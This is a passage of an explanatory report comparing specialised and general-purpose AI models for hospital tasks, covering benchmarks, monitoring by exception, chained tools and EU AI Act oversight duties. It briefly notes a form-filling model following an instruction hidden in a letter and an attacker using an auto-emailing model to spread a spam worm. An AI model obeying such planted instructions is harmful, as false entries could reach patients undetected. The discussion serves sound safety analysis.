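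Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, argues that safety belongs to a whole system, including its users and their procedures. Parts that work perfectly can still cause an accident together. A system can also be safe when some of its parts are unreliable. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but pilots can fly safely because they get live measurements and train for sudden changes. On this view, no general-purpose model can be safe by itself, and Dobbe suggests simpler models for many safety-critical uses.

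But a narrow model cannot be safe by itself either. A model that almost always copies allergies correctly is still dangerous if nurses take a blank entry to mean that the patient has no allergies. So the hospital has to test both how the model fills in the form and how staff use it. This is easier with a narrow tool, because staff can plan for a small set of possible outputs.

### Are specialised models more accurate?

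Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop (2025), in *Transforming AI from Generalist Tools to Specialised Teammates*, compared a specialised model with six leading general-purpose ones. Ashton-Lelliott works for RegGenome, which made the specialised model by fine-tuning Mistral 3 Instruct, an older open model with 24 billion parameters, on regulations that experts had labelled. Wardrop is a Cambridge professor who founded the research project to which RegGenome belongs. In the main test, each model labelled 713 pages of anti-money-laundering rules with whichever of 164 categories applied to each page. A second test used rules on cryptocurrency.

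The scores below combine the share of correct labels a model found with the share of its labels that were correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Money laundering | Cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|
| RegGenome, trained on these categories | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Grok-4 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Mistral 3 Instruct, before fine-tuning | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| RegGenome version not trained on these categories | 0.38 | Not reported |

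The last row suggests that RegGenome's lead came from training on the exact categories, because without that training a model specialised in regulation did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The categories were also RegGenome's own, and the general-purpose models, which are now old, were given only a prompt. RegGenome's model cost $0.20 for the main test, against $16 for Gemini, but its score of 0.58 still leaves many errors for people to correct.

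Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop also ran the commercial models five times on the same pages, and most gave noticeably different results each time. RegGenome's model hardly varied, which makes it easier to test because a result is likely to hold the next day. But the ordinary open models they hosted themselves were just as stable, except when one wrote out its reasoning, so specialisation does not explain the stability.

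A comparison with newer models also favoured a specialised tool. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 physicians compare answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, a tool for answering doctors' questions. The physicians saw two answers at a time without knowing which system wrote them. Each system's score was:

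win difference = (wins − losses) ÷ comparisons

OpenEvidence scored 24.7% for accuracy, Claude −1.5%, Gemini −2.1% and GPT-5.5 −21.1%. Academic researchers led the study, but OpenEvidence sent out the surveys and supplied the 620 main questions, which came from its own users. On questions from HealthBench, a public test, OpenEvidence's accuracy score fell to 14.1%. Physicians also tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, which probably lowered GPT-5.5's score because its answers were usually shorter. OpenEvidence answers open questions across medicine in free text, so it is not narrow in the sense that makes testing easier.

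In October 2026, *FrontierMat* (2026) tested the more recent GPT-6-Astra on research problems about materials, and the model scored 53.7%. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters scored 36.7% before specialised training and 55.4% afterwards, which is too close to GPT-6-Astra's score to say which model was better.

Other comparisons favour general-purpose models. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), which tested 38 models on clinical reasoning, GPT-5.2 scored 39.2% and clearly beat the best medical model. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) found that four science models averaged 25.0%, compared with 37.3% for 24 general-purpose models. However, these models differ in age and size as well as specialisation. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* notes the same problem in its own similar results. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) avoided much of this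 problem by comparing 8-billion-parameter models from the same Llama family. The medically fine-tuned model understood medical jargon less well than the general-purpose one and was more overconfident.

Specialised models seem to do best at assigning fixed categories, especially ones they have trained on. In *PsychiatryBench*, the medical model MedGemma beat nearly all the general-purpose models at classifying specific disorders but trailed the best of them on management plans. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a classifier with only 0.1 billion parameters that sorted patients' requests better than two much larger language models. The comparison was unequal because only the classifier had trained on that hospital's data, but a hospital with enough labelled examples could gain the same advantage.

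Such a model might therefore suit the allergy form, while a general-purpose model might write better discharge letters. Restricting the job can help a general-purpose model too. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that most agents did worse when handling many kinds of task in one setting than when working in a single domain, with average drops of 10% to 30%.

If the narrow tool is less accurate, staff have more errors to catch. Suppose it gets 10% of forms wrong and staff notice 60% of the errors. Of every 1,000 forms, 100 are wrong and 40 of those get through. A more accurate tool might get only 3% wrong but make subtler mistakes, of which staff notice 30%. Then 21 wrong forms get through, so the tool that is harder to check is still safer. The narrow tool would need an error rate below 5.25% to do better.

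### Monitoring by exception

Many monitors look for particular harms, such as help with a cyberattack. When a system has a fixed task, its operator can instead describe normal output and flag everything else. This approach, called monitoring by exception, needs no list of harms, so it can catch misbehaviour that nobody predicted.

Suppose the hospital's form has five fields: the patient's record number, the date of the letter, the referring clinic, the urgency and any drug allergy. A short program can check that the record number exists, that the date is not in the future, and that the other three entries come from approved lists. It can also raise an alarm if the model tries to open a network connection, which this task never requires. If a letter reports a penicillin allergy, the program would treat these outputs as follows:

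| What the model produces | What the monitor does |
|---|---|
| Five valid entries, with the allergy given as "penicillin" | Accepts a correct form |
| A paragraph of treatment advice | Flags it because it is not a form |
| A sixth field containing a web address | Flags the extra field |
| "See letter" in the allergy field | Flags an entry that is not on the list |
| Five valid entries, with the allergy given as "none stated" | Accepts a false form |

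The monitor cannot detect a well-formed false entry, whether the model overlooked the allergy or followed an instruction hidden in the letter.

Such errors are common in tests. Singh and colleagues at the software company JigsawStack found that GPT-5.4 filled in forms in the correct format 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its entries were right. Their scoring was strict, since "United States" counted as wrong if the expected answer was "American". Larger models were not reliably better. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters got 80.1% of entries right, and an older one with 235 billion got 78.6%.

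In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), people corrected 272 of 858 entries (31.7%) in a sample of 100 correctly formatted forms. Some model providers can force a model's output to fit a form, but *ExtractBench* (2026) found that this can make the entries less accurate. Even if each entry had an independent 99% chance of being right, about 5% of five-field forms would contain a false entry that could pass the monitor.

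The hospital can catch some of these errors by watching totals. If 12% of letters normally report an allergy, 500 letters a week should produce about 60 such entries. If only 20 appear one week, something has probably gone wrong. But one missed allergy would barely change the total. Staff can also compare a random sample of forms with the letters, though they need to prepare the correct answers carefully. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) found major errors in the answer keys of existing tests.

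A strict form can also lose information. If a patient once reacted to the dye used in a scan and the form's list of allergies doesn't include it, the model has no correct entry to choose. Adding a free-text field would solve this, but the program could not check what the model wrote there. For the same reason, monitoring by exception is of little use for discharge letters. It could flag a letter with no follow-up section, but not one with the wrong follow-up plan.

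### When narrow systems are joined together

A hospital that prefers narrow tools may end up with several that pass information to one another. Suppose one tool fills in the form and another checks prescriptions for allergies. The first writes "none stated" when a letter does not mention allergies, as its designers intended. The second treats "none stated" as confirmation that the patient has no allergies. Each tool passes its own tests, but together they could let a doctor prescribe penicillin to someone who is allergic to it.

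Errors also accumulate. If three tools each handle 95% of cases correctly and their errors are independent, all three will be correct in about 86% of cases (0.95³). The hospital can estimate this rate by testing each tool separately, but those tests would not reveal the misunderstanding about "none stated". Adding tools also creates more places for such misunderstandings, since five tools can form 10 pairs and ten can form 45.

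Limiting each tool's access helps, but not if other software acts on the tool's output without checking it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of a model whose replies go out automatically as emails. An attacker could use it to spread a spam worm (a message that makes each recipient's system send it on), even if the model can only write text.

Relins and Birks would treat a whole chain as general-purpose if a general-purpose model performs any step in it. Even if that step only fills in a form, the model's errors can spread, because a false entry in the correct format passes to the next tool as easily as a true one. Using a single general-purpose model for every step would avoid the handovers between tools, but it might leave no intermediate results to inspect.

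Joining tools together also makes it less clear who is responsible, although clear responsibility is supposed to be an advantage of narrow systems. If the patient receives penicillin, each supplier can show that its own tool met its specification, and the doctor who signed the prescription may take the blame for a fault the hospital could have foreseen. To avoid this, the hospital could put one person in charge of the handovers and test the whole chain with invented patients whenever any tool changes, including some with no allergy information in their letters.

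## What oversight does the law attach to scope and size?

Under the European Union's AI Act, the duty to oversee a system depends mainly on its purpose. A hospital that ranks emergency patients with a 1-billion-parameter model will have to log and supervise it just as it would a model a thousand times larger. Size matters indirectly, through the amount of computing used in training, and mostly affects companies that develop general-purpose models.

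The Act gives most duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. A hospital is usually a deployer, but it can become a provider without intending to.

### Which systems are high-risk?

Most oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. *Article 6*, the European Commission's online copy of the legal text, gives two routes into this class, neither of which depends on a model's number of parameters or amount of computing. The first covers products and their safety components that must pass an outside assessment under EU product-safety law, as many medical devices must. The second covers uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and triaging emergency patients.

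The hospital's letter-writing tool probably falls outside both. Annex III does not list discharge letters, and software that only summarises existing notes is unlikely to be a medical device. If the tool also recommended treatments, it would probably be a medical device, and it would then be high-risk if it needed an outside assessment.

Classification starts from the purpose that the provider gives in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm Gowling WLG says in *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* that a provider can't avoid a high-risk classification with a disclaimer or an artificially narrow description.

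The Act makes some allowance for narrow scope. A system on the Annex III list is exempt if it poses no significant risk and does one of four limited jobs: performing a narrow procedural task, improving work a person has already finished, looking for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or preparing material for an assessment. One example of a narrow procedural task, according to the law firm Freshfields, is turning free text into structured data.

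This exemption doesn't extend to regulated products, so a medical device that needs an outside assessment is high-risk no matter how narrow its job is. It also doesn't cover profiling, which includes using personal data to evaluate someone's health. Dividing a job among several narrow tools may not avoid the high-risk label either. According to Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidelines exclude a component only if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. If one program copies symptoms onto a form and a second uses that form to rank emergency patients, the first would probably count as part of the high-risk system.

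### Logs, people and monitoring after sale

The provider of a high-risk system must build it to record events automatically throughout its life. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs are for spotting risks and substantial changes, monitoring the system after sale, and monitoring it in use. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. The Act requires a record of relevant events, which doesn't obviously mean a copy of everything the model writes.

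The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the system's output, overrule it and stop the system safely. But the article does not generally require a person to approve each output. Oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so having someone monitor for exceptions might be enough. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, where two qualified people must normally confirm each match before anyone acts on it.

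The deployer, such as a hospital, chooses the overseers, who need competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think that a system is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also immediately report serious incidents, including any malfunction that leads, even indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health. The provider must keep collecting and reviewing experience from use so that it can correct faults.

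### What applies now

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, six days before the first of them would have applied. The current dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*:

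| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only postpone excessive demands on high-risk systems without removing them. The duties for medical devices could still become lighter, because the Commission must specify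 by August 2027 where product law already protects people well enough to limit the Act's requirements.

### Generality and training compute

Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which already apply. Tech Jacks Solutions notes that the Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, or FLOP). The model must also be able to do a wide range of tasks, so a model that only transcribes speech would not qualify, even above that threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which classes it as a model with systemic risk.

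A common estimate of training compute is:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Likely status if the model can do many tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²² FLOP | Just below the general-purpose threshold |
| 1 billion | 36 trillion | 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP | General-purpose |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP | General-purpose |
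| 120 billion | 15 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumed to have systemic risk |

The first two models are the same size, but only one counts as general-purpose. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) adds that a smaller version of a general-purpose model still counts as general-purpose.

According to the copy of the guidelines hosted by PPC Land (2025), every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers must also document the model and give information to companies that build on it, although many openly licensed models are exempt from these duties. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, test them against attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, according to The Star's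 *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025).

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports. By November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). This oversight does not include checking whether a model leaves allergies out of a hospital's letters.

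### When fine-tuning brings new duties

An organisation that fine-tunes a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one. The Act sets no threshold for this, but Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that under the Commission's guidelines, the organisation takes on a model provider's duties if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute.

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes the first model in the table on 15 million tokens of letters, going through them once. This takes 6 × 1 billion × 15 million = 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The threshold is a third of 9 × 10²², or 3 × 10²² FLOP, more than 300,000 times as much, so hospitals will hardly ever reach it.

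They could much more easily become the provider of a high-risk system. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens to anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a high-risk purpose. A modification is substantial if the provider's original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or changes the purpose. Fine-tuning a purchased triage model on local records could meet this test even if it takes very little computing. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) argues that the rules need to be clearer about when these provider duties arise and how far they extend.

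### Two ways to rank emergency patients

For the letter-writing tool, the choice between a small model and a rented one would probably trigger no high-risk duties at all. Emergency triage is a better test. Suppose one hospital buys a triage system built on a small model that a specialist supplier trained for the task. Another rents a general-purpose model and writes its own prompt and software to do the same job. The second hospital becomes the provider of its system as well as its deployer. From December 2027, these will be the main duties:

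| Duty | Small model, bought as a triage system | Rented general model, adapted by the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | The supplier builds it in; the hospital keeps the logs it controls | The hospital builds it in and keeps the logs |
| Human review | The supplier designs the controls; the hospital appoints trained staff | The hospital does both |
| Monitoring in use | The hospital monitors and informs the supplier, which reviews experience from its customers | The hospital monitors and reviews its own system |
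| Serious incidents | The hospital tells the supplier, then the authorities; the supplier also reports | The hospital reports to the authorities; the model's developer reports to the Commission if its model has systemic risk and is involved |

The second hospital must also put its system through a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements, and register it. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists both as provider duties. The hospital may need the developer's help with them. Article 25 requires the original provider of a repurposed system to share documents, disclose known faults and give access for testing, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk use. A hospital should therefore read the supplier's terms before it builds anything.

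The first hospital has less work to do because someone else is the provider of its system, not because the model is small. If it had trained the small model itself, it would have had the duties of both a provider and a deployer. If the second hospital had bought a finished triage product that ran on the large model, it would have been only a deployer.

### Data protection at any size

The AI Act leaves the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, almost entirely unchanged, and the GDPR has no exception for small models. The hospital needs a legal basis for using patients' records and must meet stricter conditions because the records concern health. It must use no more data than it needs, keep the data secure, and sign a contract with any supplier that processes the data on its behalf. Before high-risk processing, it must assess the risks to patients, and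 Article 26 of the AI Act requires it to use information from the system's provider in that assessment.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect someone. A triage ranking that nobody reviewed might break this rule, whichever model produced it. The GDPR applies to locally run models too, and possibly to a model's weights if the model has memorised patients' names.

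### The United States looks only at the top

In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July.

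This framework concerns a model's capability before release, while the EU's high-risk rules concern its use afterwards. The framework would not cover either hospital's triage system, though other US laws on medical devices and health records could.

### Are the compute thresholds out of date?

The 10²⁵ threshold reflects the technology of 2023. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models could soon pass it (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Tech Jacks Solutions, using data from the research group Epoch AI, counted 12 that already had. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany want a higher threshold to spare local firms, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio have supported revising it and letting developers rebut the presumption. The Commission put a review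 among its 2026 priorities (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026), but the figure was still in the Act after the July amendments.

A fixed computing threshold can include models that are no longer unusually capable and, as training becomes more efficient, miss capable models that needed less computing. The Act partly addresses both problems by letting a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite being above the threshold, and by letting the Commission designate a model below it.

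Compute also has a practical advantage, since developers can estimate it before training begins but can test capabilities only once they have a model. That makes it a reasonable way to choose which models to examine first. It is a poor measure of safety, however, because models of similar size can differ greatly in how well they resist attacks.

### Can a law make people less trusting?

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe that Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt that it will do much to reduce automation bias. The provider has to make it possible for the deployer's staff to be aware of the bias, but it arises partly from their motivation and working conditions, which the provider doesn't control. The duty is also hard to enforce, because an authority would often need to know the right decision to prove that a reviewer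 trusted a system too much, and the right decision may be impossible to establish.

Deployers have duties too, since Article 26 requires them to give overseers training, authority and support. A hospital could partly solve the problem of proof by testing its reviewers with planted errors, since it would know the right answers. The Act does not explicitly require such a test. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that technical standards refer to current research on automation bias, which could make such tests ordinary practice. They also ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself as a risk, instead of only requiring awareness of it.

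Awareness seems a weak remedy, because it doesn't make rare errors easier to spot. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a practitioner who warns that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea". A hospital could meet the Act's requirements to appoint trained staff, keep logs and install a stop button, and still not know how many errors its reviewers catch.
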